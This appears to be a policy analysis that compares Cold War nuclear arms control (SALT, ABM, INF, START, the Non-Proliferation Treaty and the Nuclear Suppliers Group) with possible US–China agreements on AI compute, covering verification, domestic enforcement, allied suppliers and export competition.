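How much US–Soviet arms control helps the case for AI agreements depends on why it worked. One possible reason is that only two parties were involved. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a different explanation, that rivals can limit a weapon only when each can see what the other is building, either from outside or through inspections that do not reveal too much else.

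### From the hotline to START

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States proposed a direct communications link between the two heads of government. The Soviet Union accepted the following April. A history published by the Stanley Center (2020) describes the hotline as the first exception to a long stalemate in arms control. The agreement made each government responsible for the equipment on its own territory and for getting messages promptly to its leader (Federation of American Scientists, *Memorandum of Understanding*, 1963). Neither side stood to gain by ignoring the hotline, as is true of any incident channel.

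That summer the two governments, together with Britain, also banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests, which seismometers could not always distinguish from earthquakes. According to the appendix to Coe and Vaynman's article, the two sides could not agree on how many inspections would settle doubtful cases. The Soviet government regarded compulsory inspections as a cover for espionage.

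The first limits on long-range missiles came in May 1972, after two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The resulting Interim Agreement, or SALT I, froze the number of launchers, meaning underground silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and launch tubes on submarines. Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives these figures:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
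|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launch tubes, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

Either side could add launch tubes up to its maximum only by dismantling older launchers. The Soviet Union therefore kept about 1.4 launchers for every American one. The United States accepted this because it led in bombers and warheads, and the agreement limited neither. Both sides could still put several warheads on each missile.

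The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the two leaders signed on the same day, limited each side to 200 missile interceptors, and later to 100. Each government checked both agreements by "national technical means", meaning satellites and other intelligence that needed no help from the other side. According to the State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, intensive research had gone into finding ways to verify limits without entering the other country. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide things from it.

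The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites alone could not verify the ban, because the missiles were small and sat on vehicles that could move at night. Inspectors therefore checked the original stocks, watched the missiles being destroyed, confirmed that sites had closed, made visits at short notice and permanently monitored the gate of one missile factory in each country.

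The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) cut each side's long-range forces to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, under agreed counting rules. It combined satellite monitoring with inspections and regular data exchanges. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the US Department of Defense credits it with the largest reductions in the history of arms control.

No court or outside power enforced these treaties. The ABM Treaty set up a joint commission to discuss complaints, but the commission could not impose sanctions (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). A government that cheated mainly risked losing the deal and facing a new arms race, since its rival could build more weapons in its own factories.

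This threat did not always work. The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on a country's borders and face outwards, so that they could not help guide a nationwide defence. The Soviet Union nevertheless built one deep inland, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Eric Edelman, a former US under secretary of defense, wrote in a 2021 brief for CSBA, a defence think tank, that Moscow had to address such violations before the major treaties at the end of the Cold War were possible. Getting caught mattered to Moscow because it wanted further agreements.

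The INF Treaty is a worse precedent. Edelman dates Russia's decision to develop missiles the treaty banned to around 2008. The United States spent over five years trying to bring Russia back into compliance, then left the treaty in August 2019. People who think enforcement needs a chokepoint can fairly cite this case, since the main penalty for cheating was the end of the treaty, which also freed Russia to build the missiles openly.

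Even so, the INF Treaty held for about twenty years before Russia began to break it. The ABM Treaty lasted nearly thirty, until the United States withdrew under its exit clause in June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Rivals can evidently keep some arms agreements for decades without a shared chokepoint.

### What a deal needs

Coe and Vaynman's model shows how an agreement can hold when only the parties themselves can enforce it. State A wants to prevent state B from building new weapons. In each round, A either offers B a division of whatever they are disputing or takes a costly action, such as going to war, imposing sanctions or building more weapons of its own. B decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer, and then whether to invest in arms. The investment succeeds with probability λ, and A learns of a success at once.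 If the investment fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B allows monitoring.

A deal between states A and B has to meet two requirements. A must be likely enough to catch B cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The security requirement is that A must not learn so much about B's weaknesses from monitoring that it would rather attack or outbuild B than keep the deal. The difficulty of meeting both is the transparency–security trade-off. Without this trade-off, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting cheating was, because a deal would spare both sides an arms race or a war.

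Iraq in the 1990s is their starkest example. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the agency that handled his personal security. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

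If A can monitor B well enough from outside, B doesn't need to admit anyone and the security requirement no longer matters. Such a deal is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is what B can expect to lose by cheating. S is the surplus, everything the two sides save by having a deal, and the most that A can offer B for complying. B loses this reward if its investment succeeds, because A then sees the new weapons, or if the investment fails but A detects the attempt. The square bracket adds the probabilities of those two outcomes. The discount factor, δ, reduces the loss because it arrives only in the next round. The right side is the temptation to cheat. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished it, λ is the chance of getting the weapons, and k is the cost of trying.

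A needs better monitoring when its rival can arm faster. Suppose, for example, that δ = 0.95, S = 4, G = 10 and k = 0.1. If a secret programme has a 10% chance of success in each round, A must detect at least 14% of failed attempts. If the chance is 20%, A must detect at least 34%, and if it is 30%, at least 61%.

In this model, A can punish cheating only by its own efforts, and a chokepoint would make that punishment harsher. If withholding supplies left a cheater worse off by one more unit without hurting A, both S and G would rise by one, and the minimum detection rate in the 20% case would fall from 34% to 27%. A chokepoint can therefore make up for some weakness in monitoring, but it makes no difference if A detects nothing.

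In an extension of the model where both states can arm, each must be able to monitor the other, and a deal is impossible if the trade-off is too severe for either state.

### What the superpowers could see

The superpowers knew about this trade-off from the start. In 1951, the CIA reported that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviets less room to hide things but would also expose more American secrets. In 1963, American analysts thought Moscow mainly feared that inspectors would find targets for an attack on Soviet forces. Coe and Vaynman find that most of the agreements the two sides reached covered only weapons that each could monitor alone.

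In 1964, the United States proposed freezing missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, but the proposal failed. The United States wanted extensive inspections and the Soviet Union refused, though US officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections on their own soil either. By the early 1970s, reconnaissance satellites had improved enough for the United States to drop the demand. The satellites could reliably detect launchers but not missiles, so the SALT I negotiators limited launchers.

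Satellites may not have been the only reason the United States could verify limits on Soviet missiles. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that the missiles had also become easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft as for nuclear missiles. By 1971, its space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites, while its ICBMs stood in silos, so American intelligence could easily tell them apart.

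The balance of forces had also changed. Coe and Vaynman note that the 1964 freeze would have left Moscow with fewer weapons than the United States, which gave it another reason to oppose the proposal. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more launchers than the United States, so comparing the two years cannot show whether SALT I succeeded because monitoring had improved or because the Soviet Union had caught up, and both probably mattered.

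In the INF talks, the parties and the weapons stayed the same while the proposed inspections changed. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviets refused, and American officials gradually realised that under the same terms Soviet inspectors could ask to see American work on stealth and radar. Critics inside the government called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviets inspect even a cereal factory.

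In the second round, the United States proposed monitoring a single Soviet factory. It made the SS-25, which the treaty would allow, and had the equipment to make the SS-20, which the treaty would ban. The two missiles had identical first stages. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured only the second stage, so inspectors could tell which missile was leaving without opening its canister.

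Soviet politics had also changed by then. Mikhail Gorbachev's government had concluded that its generals resisted inspections largely to hide disorder and incompetence in the armed forces. Edelman attributes both INF and START I mostly to political change in the Soviet Union, which had eased the quarrel over Europe. The scanner solved a real problem, but Soviet leaders might have rejected it ten years earlier.

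### Whether two was the right number

The superpowers were more than two decades into the Cold War before they limited their long-range missiles, so two-party competition did not produce agreements by itself. Agreement was also possible with more than two parties, as in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Together with the London treaty of 1930, which added limits on smaller warships, it restrained naval competition until the mid-1930s.

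Neither naval treaty provided for inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. Five parties require more monitoring than two, but this mattered little when spies and newspapers could do the monitoring.

The great powers also discussed limits on aircraft and armies but failed to agree. Factories that made airliners could soon make bombers, and countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly. Inspections could have solved this problem, since Allied inspectors had successfully monitored Germany after the First World War. But Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen, and the United States did not want Japan to learn about its defences in the Philippines. The number of parties can't explain why the powers agreed on ships but not on aircraft.

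The superpowers had similarly mixed results in the late 1970s. In June 1979 they signed SALT II, a second agreement on long-range missiles, while their talks on banning anti-satellite weapons were making no progress. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to the technology. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian, and the Americans worried about weapons hidden on Soviet satellites. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspecting satellites closely enough would put sensitive information at unacceptable risk.

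Rough parity is more likely to have mattered, although it didn't have to be exact. Under the Washington treaty, Japan accepted three-fifths of the American and British battleship tonnage, and France and Italy about a third. But none of these treaties locked in a gap much wider than three to one. Freezing today's holdings of AI compute would lock in a gap of about seven to one, and freezing yearly production would lock in about thirty to one.

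Sceptics think the political relationship matters more than parity or monitoring. Edelman cites the strategist Colin Gray, who argued that the states most in need of arms control are the least likely to achieve it, because the quarrels that make them arm also keep them from agreeing. Coe and Vaynman reply that even bitter enemies would save money by agreeing, and that domestic hawks would have less to object to if inspections were safe. Their theory explains well why rivals limited some weapons and not others in the same period. Gray's argument seems to better explain the timing, especially the burst of treaties after 1987.

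### China and the end of New START

China has been weaker than the United States in nuclear arms, and it has refused both limits and transparency. When the Trump administration tried to bring China into a successor to New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range forces, China showed no interest. By 2021 it was building large new fields of missile silos. Vaynman and Volpe also thought China seemed unwilling to consider arms control until it caught up. American and Chinese officials held arms-control talks in November 2023, but China suspended them in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

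A weaker side has good reasons to avoid inspections. Secrecy helps protect a small arsenal, because an attacker must find the missiles before destroying them. It can also hide shortages, as Britain wanted to between the wars. Both reasons could apply to AI compute. Inspectors who counted China's chips and visited its factories might learn which foreign parts it still depended on, and therefore where American export controls would hurt most.

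The Soviet precedent is more encouraging, since Moscow rejected a freeze when it was behind and accepted one after it had caught up. But if China also waits for parity, a compute cap may not be possible until well after 2030, judging by Epoch AI's projections of Chinese chip production.

China's build-up has also weakened the agreements between Washington and Moscow. By 2020, China had more than 1,250 ground-launched missiles in the range that the INF Treaty banned for the United States and Russia. Russian officials had complained for years that the treaty restricted their country while its neighbours armed. In 2007 Washington and Moscow tried to extend the treaty to other countries, but none would join. When President Obama proposed further cuts in long-range warheads in 2013, Russia wanted China, Britain and France included in the talks. A two-party deal depends on the two parties holding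 most of the relevant weapons, and both powers had begun to doubt that they still did.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, it had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, and both governments reported meeting those limits by 2018. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. According to Good Authority, President Putin offered in 2025 to observe the limits informally for another year, but President Trump preferred to seek a better agreement. Shortly before the treaty expired, Liang and Kimball (2026) wrote in *New START on the Brink* that they saw no prospect of talks on a replacement.

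The day after New START expired, a senior US official, Thomas DiNanno, called for an approach that took account of all Russian nuclear weapons, including the shorter-range ones the treaty had left out, and of China's growing arsenal (Arms Control Today, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The US government thus no longer treats nuclear arms control as a matter for two countries.

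### Missiles and chips

A nuclear missile silo has one purpose, and a satellite can photograph it. An AI chip can run a customer-service chatbot or military planning software, and it looks the same either way. Kissinger and Allison, who argued for a two-party approach, acknowledged this problem, writing that warheads were physical objects and could be counted, whereas AI was digital and much harder to observe.

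Vaynman and Volpe give the most systematic account of why such differences matter. Nearly all technology has both military and civilian uses, so they ask how easily an outsider can tell the two apart, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If military and civilian versions look alike, a government needs closer inspections to detect cheating. If the technology is in use almost everywhere, those inspections will reveal secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. They apply these two measures to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves:

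| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with few technical obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Nuclear fuel production: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and modern space technology: almost no agreements |

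Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that have hard-to-recognise military uses and are built into many other products and weapons. The only agreement they find covering such a technology is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, because its military uses will be hard to recognise without access to the systems' inner workings and it will be part of so many other products and weapons. They conclude that international limits on military AI face insurmountable obstacles.

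AI chips seem to fit that description too. Civilian and military users can buy the same model, install it in the same kind of data centre and switch it between tasks by changing the software. But applying the theory to chips goes beyond its evidence. Vaynman and Volpe studied weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and deliberately left out components such as microprocessors. They thought most such components would also be hard to distinguish and widely used, but that states had little to gain from limiting them. If advanced AI is dangerous enough, states might have much to gain from limiting AI chips.

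A defender of the nuclear comparison can also answer that a compute cap could count every advanced chip, whoever owns it, and so would not need to separate military from civilian chips. Coe and Vaynman consider a similar idea for the 1920s, when the great powers could have made mechanised armies easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military. The obvious drawback was the economic value of cars and lorries. A cap on all AI compute would have the same drawback, and it would be severe because AI chips are now among the world's most valuable products. A limit on large training runs alone would do less economic harm, but inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing.

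Another reply is that negotiators can choose to limit whatever is easiest to see. SALT I limited silos because satellites could not count missiles, and an AI agreement could similarly limit large data centres, which need enormous buildings and a lot of power. Coe and Vaynman think that plants for making nuclear material are relatively easy to monitor for similar reasons, since they are large, few and slow. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger site suggests that outsiders can already monitor data centres to some extent.

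Chips are harder to monitor than missiles in fixed silos because a government can spread them over many smaller sites. In this respect they resemble the mobile missiles covered by the INF Treaty, which required inspectors. Existing counts of chips are also far less precise than Cold War counts of silos. SALT I could rely on an exact count of 1,618 Soviet silos, but the top of Epoch AI's range for the compute smuggled into China is more than five times the bottom. With that much uncertainty, a large breach of a cap could go undetected.

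Technologies can also leave the dead zone. Arms control for rockets became easier once missiles and space launchers had diverged, and AI chips could become easier to monitor if manufacturers designed them for it. But missiles and launchers diverged because engineers on both sides had practical reasons to build them differently. Rival governments would have to make a similar change to chips deliberately, and each would have to trust monitoring features that might also help the other to spy.

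Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies like AI, governments should try to agree on behaviour instead of capabilities. Washington and Beijing could promise not to use AI for certain kinds of attack, for example, and each could then watch for such attacks without inspecting the other's chips. Under such a promise, however, the victim can respond only after the damage is done. That may be acceptable for a limited cyberattack, but much less so if a single breach could give one side a lasting advantage.

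## Whether each government can bind its own bloc and keep others in line

SALT and START limited missiles that belonged to the two governments that signed the treaties. Most AI chips belong to companies, and some chipmakers are in third countries. A deal between Washington and Beijing would therefore limit the world's AI compute only if each government could bind its own companies, the allies that supply them and the countries that buy from them.

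### American companies

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), directing several agencies to design a "voluntary framework" for the most capable AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, after a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), this part of the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

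Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Officials feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. The ban also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company shut off access for all users (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and by 1 July it had relaxed the controls on both models. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release.

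OpenAI, at the government's request but without a formal order, released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing in practice, even though the order calls participation voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June.

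The US government can stop the release of a leading model within days, but keeping an international agreement for ten years is harder. The Center for American Progress stresses that Congress has given the president no explicit authority for this system, so a court or a later president could end it. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. The framework was still secret in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An agreement with China might require some such sharing, for example if inspectors needed to examine a model.

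Export controls are also the wrong tool for enforcing a compute cap. They govern what foreigners may receive or use, so they would give officials little power over a model that American staff trained in Texas and used only inside the company. To enforce a cap, Washington would need the power to limit how many chips a company owns or how long it runs them, and Congress would probably have to pass a law granting that power.

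### Chinese companies

Chinese companies are used to detailed government orders. In July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba switched off the customised agents in their popular chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, as rules on humanlike AI services were about to take effect. China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) also reports that Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, although users protested about losing their chat histories.

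On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The full draft would add 40 technologies to China's export control list, banning the export of 14 and restricting the export of 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would ban companies from exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, or of AI agents that serve national defence. The draft also covers some methods of designing advanced AI chips.

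The proposal would still allow a lot of business. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it would restrict the deployment of some models on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. It exempts technology already public and provides for simpler licensing for open-source exports and for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres overseas. Public consultation ran until 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading developers, have already registered transfers, according to a state-media account in 上游新闻's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026).

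China's list is broader than the American controls, and Beijing has published it, whereas Washington acted through letters and requests to individual companies. Both sets of measures govern what leaves the country, and they show that the two governments could probably carry out a supplier agreement, at least for large developers. But neither government has yet tried to impose anything like a cap on how much compute its own companies may use at home.

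Smaller traders are harder to control than large AI companies. The US government can make Anthropic withdraw a model in a day, but it has been unable to stop smugglers, who supplied about a third of the compute in China by Epoch AI's estimate.

### Whether a treaty would bind only the United States

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, accept that Beijing can control its companies but expect it to use that control to evade an AI treaty. Michaela Dodge studies defence policy at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They argue that American companies would more or less obey the treaty because the law would require it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. China is behind in models and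 hardware, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it sped up. They therefore expect Beijing to sign a treaty in order to cheat, as they say Germany did with the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union with nuclear arms control.

The best reply is that arms control between rivals has never depended on the other side's courts. American negotiators relied on satellites and the threat of a new arms race, not on Soviet judges, to hold Moscow to SALT I. The strength of Dodge and Hochberg's objection therefore depends on how much cheating Washington could detect. If inspectors could count every large data centre in China, the subordination of Chinese law to the Party would matter little. The objection would be very strong against an agreement that rested on promises nobody could check, as a use pledge does.

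The claim that China would gain because it is behind also depends on successful cheating. A cap that both sides kept would favour China only if the terms let it catch up, and the US would know that before signing.

American law is also a weaker restraint than the argument implies. The United States lawfully left the ABM Treaty in 2002 by giving notice, and the events of June 2026 show how far a president can go without a new statute. Still, secrets get out more easily in the United States than in China. An American company that secretly broke a cap would have to worry about whistle-blowers, journalists, shareholders and lawsuits, so Beijing might learn of a breach without inspections. Washington could not count on the same in China, so it would need more intrusive monitoring than Beijing would, and Beijing could object that such terms were unequal.

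Dodge and Hochberg's German example is instead about a failure of enforcement. They say the other parties to the Versailles treaty knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to respond. Better inspections would not have helped, and if the Allies had been willing to act, Germany would not have needed to be more law-abiding.

### Allies with their own factories

Beijing has few allies to consult about chips, but Washington leads a coalition. The United States depends on the Netherlands for lithography machines, South Korea for high-bandwidth memory, Taiwan for logic dies and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron for other chipmaking equipment. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) concludes that the United States cannot substantially slow China's progress without these partners.

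Washington has used both persuasion and pressure. In 2023, it persuaded Japan to restrict exports of important chipmaking equipment. Some Japanese politicians and executives objected that this might provoke Beijing and would hurt companies with many Chinese customers. Washington also claims authority over certain foreign products that contain enough American parts or were made using American technology. The newsletter Geopolitechs credits these rules with keeping ASML and Tokyo Electron from selling advanced machines to China, and notes that Beijing has since written its own version.

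However, Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warns that Japan and the Netherlands could delay new restrictions or even drop existing ones if Washington treated its allies too harshly. Dropping them would let Chinese chipmakers catch up quickly. Park recommends that Washington acknowledge the losses its controls cause in allied countries and compensate for them.

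The allies' interests make American promises to Beijing more believable than American threats. If Washington promised to allow sales of HBM in return for a cap on Chinese training runs, Beijing could believe it, because South Korea would probably be glad to sell more memory. South Korea's government might hesitate to carry out a threat to cut off HBM if China broke the cap, because South Korean companies would lose customers over a dispute between two other countries.

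Taiwan is a special case because Beijing regards the island as part of China and would not sign a treaty with Taiwan's government as a party. Washington would therefore have to take responsibility for TSMC's compliance without Taiwan taking part in the negotiations.

If a deal needed all four of these suppliers as well as the two principals, six parties would have to keep it. If each has an independent 95% chance of complying, as assumed earlier, the chance that all six comply is 74%, compared with 90% for two parties. That probably overstates the difficulty, because the Netherlands has much less reason than China to cheat on a limit to AI training. But a formally bilateral agreement would still need several governments to carry it out.

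### When customers can choose between suppliers

A sole supplier can attach conditions to what it sells. The Biden administration tried this with the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which divided the world into three groups. Close allies could buy American AI chips almost freely, and countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could not buy them at all. Most countries were in between. Each could import up to 50,000 H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027, which is fewer than Huawei's Horinger site alone can hold. A country could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington. Data-centre companies could exceed the caps if they met strict security and reporting rules, and American companies also had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States.

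The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, saying it would have stifled innovation. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration's later programme for promoting AI exports should serve American foreign policy and do more than approve deals that companies would make anyway. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, quotes a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, describing the goal as "maximizing tokens inferenced by American models running on American hardware". Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A government with that goal will be reluctant to impose conditions that drive buyers away.

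The more serious obstacle is a second supplier. Suppose a Gulf state values a batch of American chips at 100 and pays 70, gaining 30. If there is no other seller, it will accept safety conditions that reduce its gain by up to 30, such as regular inspections or a ban on certain customers. Now suppose China offers a batch that the buyer values at 60, at a price of 50 and with no conditions. The buyer can gain 10 from China, so it will accept American conditions only if they reduce its gain by 20 or less. If Chinese chips improve until the buyer would gain 30 from either seller, the Americans can't impose any conditions without cutting their price. In general, a supplier's conditions can reduce the buyer's gain only to what the buyer would get from its next best offer.

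By that reasoning, Washington still has a lot of leverage over chip buyers. China still produces very little AI compute compared with the American-centred supply chain, and Chinese companies want most of what China makes. Only a few countries could turn to Huawei instead. The Carnegie Endowment described Chinese competition in 2025 as latent but real, and thought it could surge if Washington restricted sales too much.

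Competition in AI models is much further along. AsiaOne reports that Chinese models have gained ground abroad because they are cheap and improving. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that American limits on releasing new models could shift foreign sales to Chinese rivals. A customer that cannot get GPT-5.6, or dislikes the terms, can use a Chinese model the same day.

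The two suppliers could avoid this by colluding, like two companies that agree not to undercut each other. Suppose each earns 5 a year by selling to half the market with safety conditions. A supplier that drops its conditions takes the whole market for a year and earns 10. After that, its rival drops them too, and each earns 5 again. Selling without conditions also does harm, for example by arming criminals or hostile states, and this harm reduces each supplier's payoff by h every year that such sales continue.

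Undercutting therefore gains 5 − h in the first year and loses h in every later year. If h is less than 5, collusion holds as long as the discount factor, the weight suppliers give each year relative to the one before, is at least 1 − h/5. When the harm is 0.5 a year, the discount factor must be at least 0.9. When the harm is 3 a year, 0.4 is enough. Collusion is easiest where careless exports would hurt both suppliers badly and the sales at stake are small. It also requires each supplier to notice when the other drops its conditions, which may be difficult if this happens in a private contract.

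### How the superpowers restricted nuclear technology

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) interprets the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons. Each superpower had most to fear from the other's allies getting the bomb, so each could offer to restrain its own. Washington gave up a plan for a NATO fleet with jointly controlled nuclear missiles, which Moscow feared would bring West Germany closer to having its own. In the 1970s, Washington also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop work that could have led to nuclear weapons.

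The superpowers shared intelligence for this purpose. In August 1977, Soviet officials told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. American intelligence confirmed it, and Western governments pressed South Africa not to test.

Selling nuclear technology was more competitive. In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. France was then planning to sell South Korea and Pakistan plants for extracting plutonium from used fuel, and in 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil technology for extracting plutonium and enriching uranium. That year, seven countries (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan) began meeting in London to agree on common conditions for sales. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group,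 whose guidelines, published in 1978, required buyers to accept international inspections, promise not to make nuclear explosives and obtain the same promises from anyone to whom they passed the technology on.

The suppliers most inclined to undercut the others in those years were American allies, so an understanding between Washington and Moscow was not enough. France eventually dropped both of its planned sales under American pressure, but West Germany kept its contract with Brazil. This problem is smaller for AI chips because Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese firms mostly supply machines and parts for chips that American companies design, and do not sell rival AI chips in large numbers.

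The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules also weakened when large suppliers wanted exceptions for countries they favored. In 2008, its members exempted India at the urging of the United States. China joined in 2004 but kept building reactors in Pakistan, saying an older contract allowed it. A supplier agreement on AI would face similar disputes about whom to exclude. The war in Ukraine led China to restrict exports of some drone technologies, while Beijing remained critical of sanctions against Iran and North Korea, according to a report by China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch network of China specialists.

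Collusion on nuclear exports was easier because both superpowers cared far more about who got the bomb than about profits from reactors, so h was high, and the market was small. Collusion is harder for ordinary AI chips because sales are enormous and much of the harm is uncertain. Washington and Beijing would find it easier to agree to keep the most dangerous models from criminals and terrorists, who are not important customers for either.

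The two governments already give similar reasons for their controls. The American order of June 2026 applies to models based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. China's commerce ministry wants to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If both governments tighten their rules for their own reasons, they may achieve some of the effects of collusion without negotiating.

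Openly released models are the main gap in each government's control over its bloc. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that make it work. Neither government can recall a published model. Washington may also struggle to prevent publication, because recent Supreme Court rulings leave it only a narrow legal path, according to Thorlin (2026) in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*.

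### The countries in between

Many people doubt that the world is bipolar in AI. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues that attention to the two leaders hides what everyone else is doing. His project analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies such as the United Nations, the African Union, the G20 and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). He expected them to split between American and Chinese approaches, but found similar priorities, including data protection and accountability for automated decisions. ASEAN, for example, wants governments to tell citizens when an AI system affects a decision about them, while the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on officials to approve systems before use. Turbov regards these as two ways to achieve the same result.

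Turbov's evidence is mostly about rules for using AI, where the middle powers clearly matter. If Washington and Beijing promised each other not to use AI for some kind of attack, others could still carry it out. Turbov points out that capable models now run on consumer hardware, and thinks many governments will have to respond to such threats together. But agreeing on data protection doesn't give ASEAN or the African Union any say over how many chips anyone makes.

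Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of the compute these countries hold. If the 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025 were a third of its compute, China had about 2 million. That was about 10% of the world's compute, so the world total would be about 20 million. The 18% located outside both countries would then be about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice China's total.

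Much of this belongs to American cloud companies with data centres abroad. The five largest American owners hold 71% of the world's AI compute. If China owns about another 10%, at most 19% is left for everyone else, including other American companies such as SpaceX, whose Colossus 2 has a capacity of more than a million H100-equivalents. Companies and governments outside the United States and China therefore probably own well under a fifth of the world's compute, divided among dozens of countries.

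A cap that ignored other countries would still have a large gap. If it counted only chips on American and Chinese soil, companies could build their next data centres in the Gulf or India. Counting chips by owner would close that route for American and Chinese companies, but local companies could still buy chips and rent them out. Washington could limit this by controlling exports. If 18% of the American-centred chain's 2026 output goes to other countries, they will receive about 6 million H100-equivalents that year, more than they had in total at the end of 2025. Suppliers' decisions about new chips therefore matter more than the chips these countries already own.

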